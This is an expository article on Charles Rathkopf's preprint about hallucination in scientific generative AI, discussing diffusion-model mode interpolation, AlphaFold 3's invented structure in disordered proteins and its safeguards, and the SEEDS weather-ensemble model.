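# Charles Rathkopf on hallucination and the reliability of generative AI in science

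## Rathkopf's question and definition of hallucination

A generative AI model is a machine learning system that produces complex outputs, such as images, texts or molecular structures, by sampling from a distribution it has learned from data. Scientists use such models to reconstruct missing climate records, predict the shapes of proteins and forecast the weather. The models sometimes produce a detail that looks right but matches nothing in the world and was not in the training data. This kind of mistake is usually called hallucination.

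Charles Rathkopf, a philosopher at the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, asks how research that relies on these models can still yield knowledge. According to the notice for a colloquium talk by Rathkopf (2022), he took his doctorate at the University of Virginia in 2014 and worked at the City University of New York and Iona College before moving to Jülich. Much of his earlier work, as listed in the online philosophers' directory PhilPeople, concerns brains and what scientists can learn about minds by measuring them.

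Rathkopf gives his answer in a preprint, *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, which he posted in April 2025 and revised in January and August 2026. His argument changed across these versions, and the August 2026 version is his current view. It lists no journal, and none appears to have accepted the paper.

### Why these errors are a problem for knowledge

Rathkopf gives examples of generative models for medical imaging that drew a fracture-like line across an unbroken bone, or a lesion in healthy tissue. A clinician who believes the image may treat a condition that does not exist. Such errors are hard to spot because generative models capture short-range patterns better than long-range ones, so each small piece of an output tends to look fine even when the whole is impossible. Background knowledge helps people catch some errors, such as a generated hand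 with six fingers. But scientists often want help at the edge of what they know, where nobody can say in advance what a correct output should look like.

Rathkopf adds that more training will not eliminate such errors, because training examples cover only a small fraction of the possible outputs. Another problem is opacity, which means that nobody can follow how a model's internal steps lead to its output. In a traditional scientific model, a parameter often stands for something, such as a friction coefficient, and a scientist who doubts a result can check it. It is unclear whether the individual parameters of a deep neural network stand for anything. The philosopher Kathleen Creel points out that with some large computer simulations, researchers at least know which algorithm the program should carry out. They don't know this for neural networks, so they cannot trace a false output to the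 step that went wrong.

If reliabilism is right, a scientist could learn something from an opaque model, provided the model is reliable. This view in the theory of knowledge, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified, or counts as knowledge if true, when a reliable process produced it, even if the believer does not understand the process. For example, people with good eyesight know that there is a cup on the table without knowing any optics.

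Hallucination puts that proviso in doubt. A track record of success on familiar cases is the obvious evidence of reliability, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. The philosopher Eamon Duede calls trust based only on such a track record "brute inductivism". Rathkopf therefore needs better grounds for calling the use of these models reliable, and he first has to specify which errors he means.

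### How a diffusion model fills a gap

Both of Rathkopf's main cases involve diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step until a structured output remains. During training, an algorithm adds random noise to real examples over many steps until almost nothing but noise is left, and a neural network learns to remove it. At each step, the network estimates which small change would make the noisy object more like real data. The score function gives the direction of that change. It is the gradient of the log density, ∇ log q(x), where q(x) is the density of the data around a point x.

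An example with one number per output shows where this can go wrong. The data form two equal clusters, centred on 0 and 10, each a Gaussian (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1. The score pushes samples below 5 towards 0 and samples above 5 towards 10. It changes abruptly, from about −4.4 at 4.5 to about +4.4 at 5.5. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, and a smoothed version of the score pushes too weakly near 5. A sample that drifts there can get stuck, and the model then outputs a 5, although the data contain practically no fives.

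In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues showed that this happens. They trained a small diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow clusters, centred on 1, 2 and 3 with standard deviation 0.05, and then generated 100 million samples. Some landed between the clusters, where the training set had no examples. They call this mode interpolation, a mode being a peak in the data. It became rarer with more training data or more denoising steps. When the team moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, fewer samples fell into the widened gap. With 25 clusters on a two-dimensional grid, the stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

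The most telling experiment was a control in which the team replaced the learned score function with the true one, which they could calculate because they had built the distribution themselves. The interpolation disappeared when they used the true function.

They also tried richer data. One set consisted of small black-and-white images with three columns, reserved for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, where each shape was present with probability one half. No training image could contain the same shape twice, yet about 5% of the generated ones did. The interpolation took place in the network's internal representation of the images, not pixel by pixel. A model they trained on 5,000 clear photographs of hands produced hands with missing or extra fingers. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker in this case because nobody can calculate the true score function for hands. The explanation rests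 on an analogy with the doubled shapes and on the same detection method working to some degree.

Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination as any output in the set H = {x : q(x) < ε}, where q is the distribution of the real data and ε is zero or a vanishingly small number. (Rathkopf writes ≤ instead of <, which the case ε = 0 requires because a density cannot be negative.) A user does not know q, so their filter detects hallucinations indirectly. At every denoising step, the model's output implies an estimate of the finished sample. Towards the end, this estimate stabilises for ordinary samples but keeps fluctuating for hallucinated ones. The filter measures the variance of the estimate over a chosen window of steps and discards samples with high variance.

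| Training data | What counted as a hallucination | Hallucinations removed | Sound samples kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three clusters on a line | A value of negligible probability, e.g. over six standard deviations out | 95% | 98% |
| 25 clusters on a grid | A point of near-zero probability | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | The same shape more than once | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | Missing or extra fingers | 80% | 81% |

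In April 2025 Rathkopf reported the 95% figure, which fits the artificial data but not the hand images. He also misdescribes the experiments as using eight clusters and grids of ten by ten cells, neither of which the 2024 paper reports. Neither detail affects his objection to the filter. When hallucinations are rare, though, such a filter can discard as many sound images as faulty ones. This happens, for example, if 5% of the shape images are faulty and the filter removes 95% of those and 5% of the rest.

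### Errors and discoveries

Rathkopf accepts the filter as a tool for artificial data. But he points out that scientists use generative models to find structure that the training data did not make explicit, and an output that falls between known clusters might reveal such structure. If every departure from the data counted as a hallucination, so would every genuine discovery, and the filter would remove most of these discoveries.

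Suppose the numbers in the two clusters at 0 and 10 measure how far open some molecule is, and instruments have recorded it closed and fully open. The density is about 0.2 at either peak and about 0.0000015 at the midpoint. The midpoint is only five standard deviations from each centre, so the six-deviation rule in the table would not flag it, and this example needs its own threshold. With ε at 0.00001, every value between roughly 4.45 and 5.55 is a hallucination by definition. Suppose also that the molecule passes through a half-open state too briefly for any instrument to detect. An output of 5 is then true, and probably the most interesting thing the model has produced. If there is no such state, the same output is false. The density at 5 is identical in the two cases, so a filter based on density discards the output in both. Measuring the variance of the model's guesses does not help,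 because the guesses depend on the model and its training data, which are also identical in the two cases.

This is a good objection to using the definition in science, but a less good one to the paper. In the experiments with artificial data, the model has nothing to be right or wrong about except the clusters in the data, so departing from the data is the same as getting the world wrong. Rathkopf also describes q in 2025 as the model's own estimate of the density, whereas Aithal and colleagues mean the distribution of the real data. On his reading, a model that often produced fives would assign them a fairly high density, so they might not count as hallucinations. The objection works on either reading, since neither quantity is a fact about the molecule. A laboratory could also keep the filter and test the flagged samples, which would address much of the worry about lost discoveries.

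Rathkopf concludes from this that the standard of correctness has to lie outside the data. He borrows a distinction that James Bogen and James Woodward drew in 1988 between data and phenomena. Thermometer readings taken as a sample of lead melts are data. They scatter, and they depend on the instrument and on whoever reads it. Scientists collect them to learn about a phenomenon, the melting point of lead, and discount a reading when they have reason to think it misleading. Similarly, a generative model's output statistically resembles its training data, but scientists use it to represent the target phenomenon, the thing in the world they want to know about.

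### The definition of August 2026

In the August 2026 version Rathkopf counts an output as a hallucination when three conditions hold:

1. It misrepresents the target phenomenon.
2. The misrepresentation is unintended.
3. The model's own generative activity introduced it.

Whether something misrepresents depends on what people take it to represent. Rathkopf's example is a website that shows generated photographs of cats. If a viewer takes each picture as a portrait of a particular cat, the pictures are hallucinations, because those cats do not exist. A viewer who takes the same pictures as samples of what cats look like learns something accurate.

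The word "unintended" excludes idealizations from the definition. Physicists knowingly make false assumptions, such as that gas particles are points or that planes are frictionless, because these make problems tractable, whereas nobody chose the phantom fracture for its usefulness.

A hallucination that someone recognizes is still a hallucination. The cat example may seem to conflict with this. If a change of reading can turn a false portrait into an accurate sample, then a radiologist who recognizes a spurious fracture line and reads the scan accordingly might seem to make the scan accurate. The best reply is probably that the conventions of a practice, not one reader's beliefs, determine what an output is supposed to show. A scan is supposed to show this patient's bone, and it shows the bone wrongly even if nobody is fooled. The answer is less clear when a whole field learns to ignore a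 certain kind of detail, since at some point the convention itself has changed.

Other definitions use a different standard. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a conceptual framework for studying AI hallucinations as a distinct form of misinformation, judges outputs against the best available evidence. This is practical for one of its examples, invented citations in legal filings, because anyone can look up whether a case exists. It is less useful for the half-open molecule. Before anyone has evidence about the intermediate state, this standard either cannot classify an output of 5 or classifies it in a way that later measurements may reverse. Under Rathkopf's definition, the output already either is or isn't a hallucination, but at the frontier of research, where his definition is most needed, nobody may be able to tell which yet.

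### What changed after April 2025

The first version centred instead on a narrower concept, corrosive hallucination, which Rathkopf constructed to pick out the errors that endanger scientific inference. Such an error had to be disruptive, meaning that it changed later reasoning and did not come from a deliberate simplification. It also had to be resistant to anticipation, meaning that researchers had no known method for systematically identifying the conditions that made it more or less likely.

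Under the second requirement, whether an error counts as a corrosive hallucination depends on what researchers know. Suppose a model draws fractures that aren't there, and a team discovers that it does so mainly on underexposed scans. The false fractures were corrosive before the discovery and are not afterward, though the model draws just as many. Rathkopf can therefore grant that generative models will always make some errors and still maintain that corrosive hallucinations are not inevitable, because an error stops being corrosive by definition once someone finds a way to anticipate it. The conclusion follows, but it is weaker than it seems because it doesn't imply that models will make fewer errors.

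In the August 2026 version, Rathkopf calls hallucination unavoidable and no longer holds that predicting an error changes what it is. He looks for reliability in the workflow, meaning the model together with the checks, scores, rankings and rules of interpretation through which its outputs reach a scientific conclusion. The April text already credited workflows with making these models usable, and described their success as neutralizing corrosive hallucinations, so the two versions differ less than the change of definition suggests. In the August version, the hallucinations remain and still count as hallucinations, and the workflow has to keep them from doing harm.

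The newer definition is also broader. Its three conditions don't require that an error matter, so an atom slightly out of place counts as a hallucination just as an invented fracture does. The number of hallucinations a model produces is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

### Blaming the model or the data

The third condition looks hard to apply. If a model is opaque, it is not obvious how anyone could show that an error came from its generative activity and not from its training data.

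Part of the answer is that researchers can find the source of an error in an opaque model without following every step. In their control experiment, Aithal and colleagues kept the same clusters but replaced the learned score function with the true one. The stray samples vanished, so the learned function was responsible. With the shapes, it was enough to know that no training image contained a repeated shape. Researchers can also vary what goes into the model. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) notes that when diffusion models are used to reconstruct what a person is seeing from recordings of brain activity, they can produce a photorealistic image even if the brain data contribute almost nothing. If researchers scramble the recording and get much the same picture, its detail comes from what the model has learned about pictures in general.

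They do need something else, such as a known distribution, a searchable training set or an input that researchers can manipulate. The true score function is available only for toy problems. For a large scientific model, the verdict will usually be probabilistic.

The third condition also raises a conceptual difficulty. Interpolation became rarer with more training data, so either a better score function or a larger dataset may have been enough to prevent a given stray sample. Generation cannot then be the sole cause. A workable reading of the condition is that the false content must be new. Sparse data may have contributed to the error, but the data did not contain the falsehood. If an instrument leaves a ghost line on every tenth scan and a model reproduces it, the error came from the data. If the model instead draws the ghost line in a place where the instrument never put it, the line came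 from the data but its position came from the model, and the third condition does not settle whether the result is a hallucination.

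## AlphaFold 3 and invented protein structure

AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structure of molecules. A user enters a protein's sequence, which is the order of the amino acids (or residues) in its chain, and can add other proteins, DNA, RNA, ions or small molecules. The model outputs a position for every atom in the combined structure. It is a useful case for Rathkopf because Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, call hallucination the biggest problem introduced by the model's design and describe what they did about it.

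AlphaFold 3's predecessor, AlphaFold 2, helped earn Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its structure component produced a point estimate, or one best answer for each input. AlphaFold 3 instead has a diffusion module, which removes noise from the coordinates of the atoms. It has to learn local chemistry, such as bond geometry, to remove a little noise, and the overall shape to remove a lot. Different starting noise can lead to different structures for the same input.

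Each of these structures has sharp local detail, even where the predicted atom positions are uncertain. This is a problem for intrinsically disordered regions, stretches of a protein with no single stable shape. Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, put disordered proteins at 30 to 40% of human proteins. AlphaFold 2 usually drew a disordered region as a long, loose ribbon, which users could recognize at a glance. AlphaFold 3 sometimes draws a compact fold or a helix instead.

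This error seems to meet all three of Rathkopf's conditions. The predicted compact fold misrepresents a region that has no such fold. Nobody intended the error, and Abramson and colleagues list it among AlphaFold 3's limitations. They also attribute it to the switch from a non-generative model to a diffusion model, which suggests that the generative process introduced it.

AlphaFold 2 makes a similar mistake, which weakens the last point. *Fold or flop*, an assessment of AlphaFold 2's predictions across whole proteomes, examined 273 proteins that had no experimental structure but did have entries in DisProt, a database of experimentally confirmed disorder. In some groups of predictions, AlphaFold 2 invented structure, mostly long helices, for up to 80% of the confirmed disordered residues. Diffusion may therefore have worsened an existing tendency. The definition also becomes awkward if "generative"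 means sampling from a learned distribution, because a false helix is then a hallucination when AlphaFold 3 produces it but not when AlphaFold 2 does, though it would mislead a biologist in the same way.

### Training on looser structures

The developers first tried to prevent the error through cross-distillation, in which one model trains partly on another model's predictions. They added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes of several proteins, to the training data. These structures usually show disordered regions as extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. Abramson and colleagues say this greatly reduced the hallucinations. For one disordered protein, they show the final model's prediction beside that of a version trained without the added structures.

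An extended loop isn't an accurate picture of a disordered region either, since the region doesn't follow any one path. It works because users know that it stands for the absence of a fixed shape. Cross-distillation thus trained the model to follow a drawing convention, which fits Rathkopf's view that what an output represents depends on how people in the field read it.

### Choosing among candidates

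Some invented structure remains after training, so the next safeguard is to generate many candidates and choose among them. In most of their tests, Abramson and colleagues ran the model with five random seeds and drew five samples from each, which gave 25 candidates per target. A part of the network called the confidence head estimates how accurate each one is. The ranking combines these estimates with a penalty for overlapping atoms and a bonus for segments exposed to the surrounding water, as disordered regions tend to be. EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute, gives the weights in its training course on AlphaFold:

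score = 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM + 0.5 × disorder − 100 × clash

Here pTM is the predicted accuracy of the overall structure, and ipTM is the predicted accuracy of the interfaces between molecules. Both range from 0 to 1. "Disorder" is the fraction of the structure that counts as disordered. "Clash" is 1 if more than half of a chain, or more than 100 atoms in it, overlap with others, and 0 otherwise. The score can range from −100 to 1.5.

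Suppose the model produces two candidate structures for a pair of proteins, and one of the proteins has a long disordered tail. The tail folds into a compact bundle in candidate A and stays loose in candidate B.

| Candidate | ipTM | pTM | Disorder | Clash | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (compact tail) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.735 |
| B (loose tail) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.834 |

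A would score higher than B on the two confidence terms alone, 0.710 to 0.684. The disorder bonus adds 0.025 to A and 0.150 to B, so B ranks first. If B also had a serious clash, its score would fall to about −99 and A would rank first.

The formula doesn't distinguish invented folds from missed ones, so B would get the same bonus even if the tail really did fold. The bonus makes sense only if invented folds are more common than missed ones among candidates with similar confidence. The developers had reason to think they are.

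Ranking also can't help if every candidate has the same fault. Cereblon, a human protein, is open on its own and closes when it binds certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases, and the ten samples of the unbound protein that Abramson and colleagues show are all closed. Penalties also leave some other errors in place. In a test on protein–ligand structures, Abramson and colleagues penalized candidates with a mirror-image version of part of a molecule, but 4.4% of the results still had this fault.

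### Reading the confidence score

The remaining safeguard labels the error without removing it. AlphaFold 3 gives each atom a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, that predicts how accurate the structure is around that atom. The underlying measure, LDDT, compares the distances between nearby atoms in a predicted structure with the same distances in the experimental one.

The confidence head learns to predict this measure. AlphaFold 2's developers could train it directly on the errors in the finished structure. This doesn't work with diffusion, because each training example covers only one denoising step and never yields a finished structure. Abramson and colleagues therefore had the model generate complete structures during training, using larger steps than usual to save time. They compared these with the experimental structures and trained the head to predict the errors. When a protein has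 no experimental structure, the head estimates the error from the network's internal representation.

Users usually see the score as a colour. The AlphaFold 3 paper uses dark blue for scores above 90, light blue for 70 to 90, yellow for 50 to 70 and orange for below 50. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* says that invented structure usually scores well below 50, and that a low score is the main warning sign when the region doesn't look like a ribbon. A biologist who sees an orange helix should therefore draw no conclusion about that region's shape, which is an example of what Rathkopf calls a workflow qualifying its output.

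This label matters a good deal because many users never check the structure in any other way. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a philosophical paper on AlphaFold, observes that most scientists take the predicted structures at face value and that their later experiments usually test something else, such as whether a candidate drug works.

One objection is that the confidence head and the diffusion module belong to the same network and use the same internal representation of how pairs of residues relate to each other. If this representation treats a disordered region as folded, the diffusion module may generate a fold and the confidence head may give it a high score. Rathkopf replies that the two have different learning objectives. The diffusion module learns to turn noise into structures like those in the training data, while the confidence head learns to predict how far the result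 is from the experimental structure. The head can therefore give a low score to a structure that the module has generated in sharp detail.

This reply is fair but incomplete. It explains how the head could catch the generator's errors, but a different objective doesn't guarantee that it will, especially on proteins unlike those in the training data. Tests are needed to establish whether it does.

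### The developers' tests

Rathkopf relies on two tests from the AlphaFold 3 paper. In one, Abramson and colleagues used 151 proteins with 46,093 residues from CAID 2, a benchmark for predicting disorder. None of these proteins closely resembled the training data. The researchers predicted which residues were disordered from pLDDT and, separately, from how exposed each residue was in the predicted structure.

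The two measures test different safeguards. If AlphaFold 3 produces a false helix and gives it a pLDDT of 30, the pLDDT measure correctly classifies the region as disordered, so it tests the label but is weak evidence of how often the model invents structure. The exposure measure is better evidence of that, because residues buried in an invented fold would look ordered. EMBL-EBI cites this test when it calls hallucinations "quite rare", but the test measures how often regions are classified correctly, not how often the model hallucinates.

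The other test checks whether the highest-confidence candidate gets more accurate as the model generates more candidates. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, picking the highest-confidence candidate would be no better than picking one at random, so an improvement is evidence that the head gives good structures higher scores. The developers grouped similar structures into clusters and tested seven categories, including 875 clusters of single protein chains, 697 of ordinary protein–protein interfaces and 58 of interfaces with antibodies.

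The improvement was large for antibodies. In a separate analysis of 65 antibody clusters, the top-ranked predictions kept getting better up to 1,000 seeds. But Abramson and colleagues report that they did not generally see such a large improvement for other kinds of molecules. This weakens the test's support for Rathkopf. Where extra seeds make little difference, the candidates may be alike, or may differ in ways the head can't detect. The test also ranked candidates separately for each interface, so it doesn't show whether the disorder bonus works.

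The developers report that confidence tracks accuracy well on recently published experimental structures too. Disordered regions often do not show up clearly in experimental structures, so these results mostly concern the parts of proteins that fold.

### Independent tests

Independent results on folded proteins are good. In CASP16, the 2024 round of a prediction competition, teams predicted structures that the organizers had not yet released. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan 2025) reports no incorrect overall folds for single protein domains. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson 2025) found AlphaFold 3 slightly better than methods based on AlphaFold 2 at predicting protein complexes.

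For disordered proteins, the results depend on whether the protein is modeled alone. *AlphaFold3 and Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) reports that AlphaFold 3's pLDDT predicts disorder in single chains about as well as AlphaFold 2's, with a Matthews correlation of 0.693, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If half of the residues were disordered and both kinds of mistake were equally common, about 15% of the residues would be misclassified. That is accurate enough for pLDDT to serve as a warning, but the correlation doesn't show how many of the mistakes were false folds with high scores.

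For structures with several chains, AlphaFold 3's average accuracy was about the same as AlphaFold 2's, but its failures were harder to predict. Features of the interface explained 58% of the variation in AlphaFold 2's accuracy and only 42% of the variation in AlphaFold 3's. The failures were also repeatable, because independent runs converged on the same structure whether it was right or wrong. This seriously limits filtering, since ranking 25 candidates can't produce a correct structure if they are all nearly identical and wrong.

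Gopalan and Narayanan chose 72 proteins from DisProt that were more than 75% disordered and generated 15 predictions for each, using three seed settings. They counted a residue as ordered if its pLDDT was above 70 and as disordered if it was below. By this measure, the predictions did not match DisProt for 32% of residues. Gopalan and Narayanan classified 22% of all residues as hallucinations and attributed the other 10% to context, because those residues are known to change between disorder and order.

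The 22% figure does not measure how often AlphaFold 3 invents structure in such residues. It includes ordered residues where the model's confidence scores were too low but it invented nothing. It also leaves out false folds with low scores, because the study classified residues by confidence and not by predicted shape. The developers describe these low-scoring false folds as the typical hallucinations.

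Still, some of the errors must be of the dangerous kind. In several proteins, more than 70% of the residues counted as hallucinations. Less than 25% of each protein was ordered, so low confidence in ordered residues can account for less than 25 of those percentage points. The other hallucinated residues, more than 45% of each of these proteins, had high confidence although DisProt lists them as disordered. If those listings are correct, the pLDDT scores did not indicate the errors.

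For 45 of the 72 proteins, DisProt had no information on whether disordered regions become ordered under some conditions, so the study could not attribute any disagreements for these proteins to context. Two of the worst cases, FapB and FapC, are building blocks of amyloid, an ordered fibre, so AlphaFold 3 may have predicted the structure they adopt in the fibre. Gopalan and Narayanan warn that a single cutoff of 70 can mislead and that their sample is small.

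### Regions that fold when they bind

The amyloid proteins belong to a larger class of proteins with disordered regions that take on a definite shape when they bind a partner. A compact prediction may therefore be wrong about the protein alone but right about the protein in its complex. Piovesan, Monzon and Tosatto (2022), in *Intrinsic protein disorder and conditional folding in AlphaFoldDB*, found that AlphaFold models were highly competitive at identifying such regions. A method described in *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3* treats residues that are both exposed and high in pLDDT as likely binding sites. High confidence in a disordered region, which Gopalan and Narayanan often counted as a hallucination, can thus be a useful clue.

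Rathkopf's definition allows for this, but the convention for reading such a prediction isn't settled. AlphaFold 3 users list the molecules to include, so a prediction for one protein should presumably show the form that protein takes when unbound. But the model learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of experimental structures, many of which show proteins bound to something, so a user could reasonably read its output as a form the protein takes in some setting. The closed form predicted for unbound cereblon is a hallucination on the first reading and accurate on the second.

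The second reading also makes the third condition harder to apply. The closed form is real, and its structure may well have been in the training data. If so, the model has put a true structure in the wrong context, much like the ghost line that appears in a new place.

If AlphaFold 3 reliably responded to context, users could settle the matter by running it with and without the partner. The evidence that it does is mixed. When Gopalan and Narayanan modelled 17 of their proteins together with molecules the proteins normally bind, 89% of residues kept the same classification as ordered or disordered. They suggest that the predictions made without the partners may already have reflected the partners' presence. Alpha-synuclein was one exception, as only 38% of its residues kept their classification and the protein became more disordered with its partner.

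Small chemical changes at a binding site can have a larger effect. Abramson and colleagues predicted the structure of the protein parkin bound to two ubiquitin molecules carrying phosphate groups. With the phosphates included, the average error was 0.42 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. When they replaced the modified residues with ordinary ones, the error rose to 9.7 ångströms against the same experimental structure, and confidence at the misplaced interface dropped. Including the phosphates generally improved accuracy across 76 clusters of phosphorylated structures, so the model does use this information. These results don't show whether it predicts the unmodified complex correctly, because every prediction was compared with the phosphorylated structure.

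### Corrections to the 2025 account

In April 2025 Rathkopf described two of AlphaFold 3's safeguards in ways he later revised. He had credited the model's reliability partly to physical penalties for overlapping atoms and implausible bonds during training. That was true of AlphaFold 2, but Abramson and colleagues say that AlphaFold 3 doesn't need such penalties, because its diffusion module learns local chemistry by removing small amounts of noise. AlphaFold 3 instead penalizes overlapping atoms when it ranks the candidates it has generated.

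This correction removes part of Rathkopf's original argument. He had argued that the laws of physics rest on evidence largely independent of the training data, so building them into training gave users a reason to rely on the model beyond its track record. A clash penalty still draws on physical knowledge, but it excludes only gross errors, and a folded helix in a disordered region easily passes it.

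Rathkopf also wrote that pLDDT measures agreement among several predictions, so that hallucinations show up as disagreement. A footnote to the same passage described pLDDT as the output of a trained predictor, and the AlphaFold 3 paper confirms the footnote. Agreement would be a poor guide because AlphaFold 3 often makes the same mistake in every run. A trained predictor such as AlphaFold 3's confidence head can flag a repeated mistake if it has learned to recognize it.

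## Weather forecasts from SEEDS and GenCast

An AlphaFold 3 user usually wants one structure, so the safeguards have to pick the best candidate or mark its doubtful parts. Weather forecasters often want a set of forecasts for the same date, because they can estimate how likely a storm is from the share of forecasts that show one. In the August 2026 version, Rathkopf's second case is SEEDS, a diffusion model that produces such sets. He argues that the set can be reliable even if some of the forecasts in it are hallucinations.

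### Why forecasters need many forecasts

Small errors in the estimate of today's weather grow into large errors over the following days. *Ensemble Forecasting*, a review from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), lists these errors and shortcomings in the models as reasons forecasts go wrong. Forecasting centres therefore run a physics-based model many times, with slightly different starting conditions and small random changes to the model itself. The resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member.

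These runs require a lot of computing power. Li, Carver and colleagues (2024) say in *Generative emulation of weather forecast ensembles with diffusion models* that centres can run only 10 to 50 members per forecast. Centres would need about 10,000 members to estimate the probability of a 1% event with a relative error below 10%.

That number follows from the formula for sampling error. If an event has probability p, its frequency among N independent members has a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(pN)). For a 1% event, the error is just under 10% with 10,000 members but about 180% with 31. With 31 members, the chance that none shows the event is 73%.

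### How SEEDS makes an ensemble

Google Research's SEEDS (Scalable Ensemble Envelope Diffusion Sampler) uses a few physics-based forecasts to generate many more. The physics-based forecasts come from the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS), the 31-member ensemble that the US weather service runs.

Li and colleagues pick two GEFS members at random as seeds and express them as departures from the normal weather for each place and date. The diffusion model uses the seeds and the normal weather to generate one weather map for the target date. Running the model again with new random noise produces another map, and most of the tests use 512 maps. SEEDS doesn't simulate the days in between, so the team trained a separate model for each of six lead times, from 1 to 16 days ahead.

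Each map covers eight quantities, including sea-level pressure, temperature at two heights and wind, on a grid of about two degrees. SEEDS was trained on 20 years of GEFS forecasts for past dates, with five members each. A second version was also trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. This version is meant to correct GEFS's systematic errors as well as enlarge the ensemble.

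SEEDS can generate 256 members in three minutes on a cluster of Google's AI chips. In tests on forecasts for 2022, the first version was slightly less accurate overall than the full GEFS ensemble, but far more accurate than the two seeds alone. It was slightly better than the full ensemble at predicting extremes, which Li and colleagues defined as values at least three standard deviations from normal. The corrected version was noticeably better than GEFS at forecasting temperature near the ground.

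Li and colleagues also looked at the heat in Lisbon on 14 July 2022. None of the 31 GEFS members from seven days earlier was as warm near the ground as the actual weather. The 16,384 members that SEEDS generated from two seeds covered the event much better. One heatwave can't show that SEEDS gave it the right probability, since an ensemble that scattered its members too widely would also have covered it. In the tests across the whole year, which are better evidence, the frequencies in the generated ensembles matched what happened more closely than the GEFS frequencies did.

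### How one member can be a hallucination

Rathkopf takes each member of a forecast ensemble to represent one way the weather might be, so a member showing heat in Lisbon isn't false merely because the day turns out cool. But a member that shows a state the atmosphere could not be in misrepresents what is possible, which can make it a hallucination by his definition.

His example involves hydrostatic balance, the near-equality between the weight of the air and the upward push of pressure. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so the vertical distance between two pressure levels depends on the temperature between them. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical study of AI weather prediction, gives the relation, which in metres is:

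thickness = (R × T / g) × ln(p_bottom / p_top)

Here R is the gas constant for dry air (287 J/kg/K), g is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and T is the layer's mean temperature in kelvin, adjusted for moisture. The layer between 1000 and 500 hectopascals is about 5,475 m thick at 270 K and 5,272 m thick at 260 K. A member that pairs 270 K with 5,272 m is incoherent, although either number alone would be unremarkable. The mismatch is equivalent to 10 K, whereas ERA5 can depart from hydrostatic balance by around 0.1 K at 500 hectopascals, according to *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025).

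This case is easy to classify because a physical law settles it. A coherent map that shows 48 °C in Lisbon next week is harder to classify. It might be a hallucination or a correct picture of a very remote possibility, and cooler weather that day would not show which.

### What the SEEDS team checked

Li and colleagues compared maps from SEEDS with samples from a simple statistical model that treats every place and quantity separately. The simple model got the range of values right but did not reproduce the relationships between them. SEEDS produced a realistic trough of low pressure west of Portugal, with matching patterns at the surface and higher up. Its maps also had about the right amount of variation at each length scale, from continents down to the limit of the grid.

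Under the heading "Hallucination or in-filling?", Li and colleagues asked whether SEEDS adds real information to the two seeds. They measured the spread of each ensemble, meaning how much its members differ at each place, and correlated it with the spread of full GEFS. Ten or more days ahead, SEEDS did well, but so did an estimate based only on the usual spread for the time of year. Between four and ten days ahead, SEEDS did better than both that estimate and the seeds, which is good evidence that it had learned something about the uncertainty of the particular forecast. Li and colleagues concede that their checks can't rule out hallucinations in individual members.

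The concession matters because the usual accuracy scores can't detect such members either. Suppose someone takes a good ensemble and shuffles the temperature maps among its members. Every place still has the same set of temperatures and the same set of pressures, so any score that uses one quantity in one place is unchanged. Yet most members now combine the temperatures of one forecast with the pressures of another. The shuffled ensemble could still give the right probability of heat, but not of heat combined with high humidity or still air.

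SEEDS's output doesn't allow an exact test of Rathkopf's example. It includes temperature only at two metres above the ground and at 850 hectopascals, roughly 1.5 km up, so users would have to estimate the mean temperature of the layer up to 500 hectopascals.

### Rathkopf's two safeguards

The first safeguard Rathkopf identifies is that each ensemble member has little effect on the forecast. A forecaster with 512 members doesn't act on any one of them, and a single false member changes a frequency by at most about 0.2 percentage points. This safeguard works even if nobody detects the hallucination, whereas an AlphaFold 3 user relies on the ranking or the confidence score to catch it.

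As a second safeguard, forecasters validate the ensemble as a whole against past weather. Rathkopf draws on the philosopher Wendy Parker, who argues that the frequencies in an ensemble are not yet probabilities. If 30% of the members show frost, the chance of frost may not be 30%, because the members may share an error or the people who chose the starting conditions may have varied them too little. Forecasters can treat the 30% as a probability if they have evidence that frost follows such forecasts about 30% of the time.

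They can often improve the match through bias correction. If a model is usually two degrees too cold, too many of its members will show frost, and adding two degrees to each before counting fixes this. GEFS has a cold bias near the ground, which helps explain why the corrected version of SEEDS did better there.

Two scores then measure how good the probabilities are. The Brier score, for events that either happen or don't, is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of frost scores 0.49 if frost comes and 0.09 if it doesn't. A forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability.

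The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to quantities such as temperature. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and the second term is 1 if the observed temperature y was at most z and 0 otherwise. If half the members show 20 °C, half show 24 °C and the observed temperature is 21 °C, the CRPS is 1 degree. If the forecast is a single temperature, the CRPS is the size of the error.

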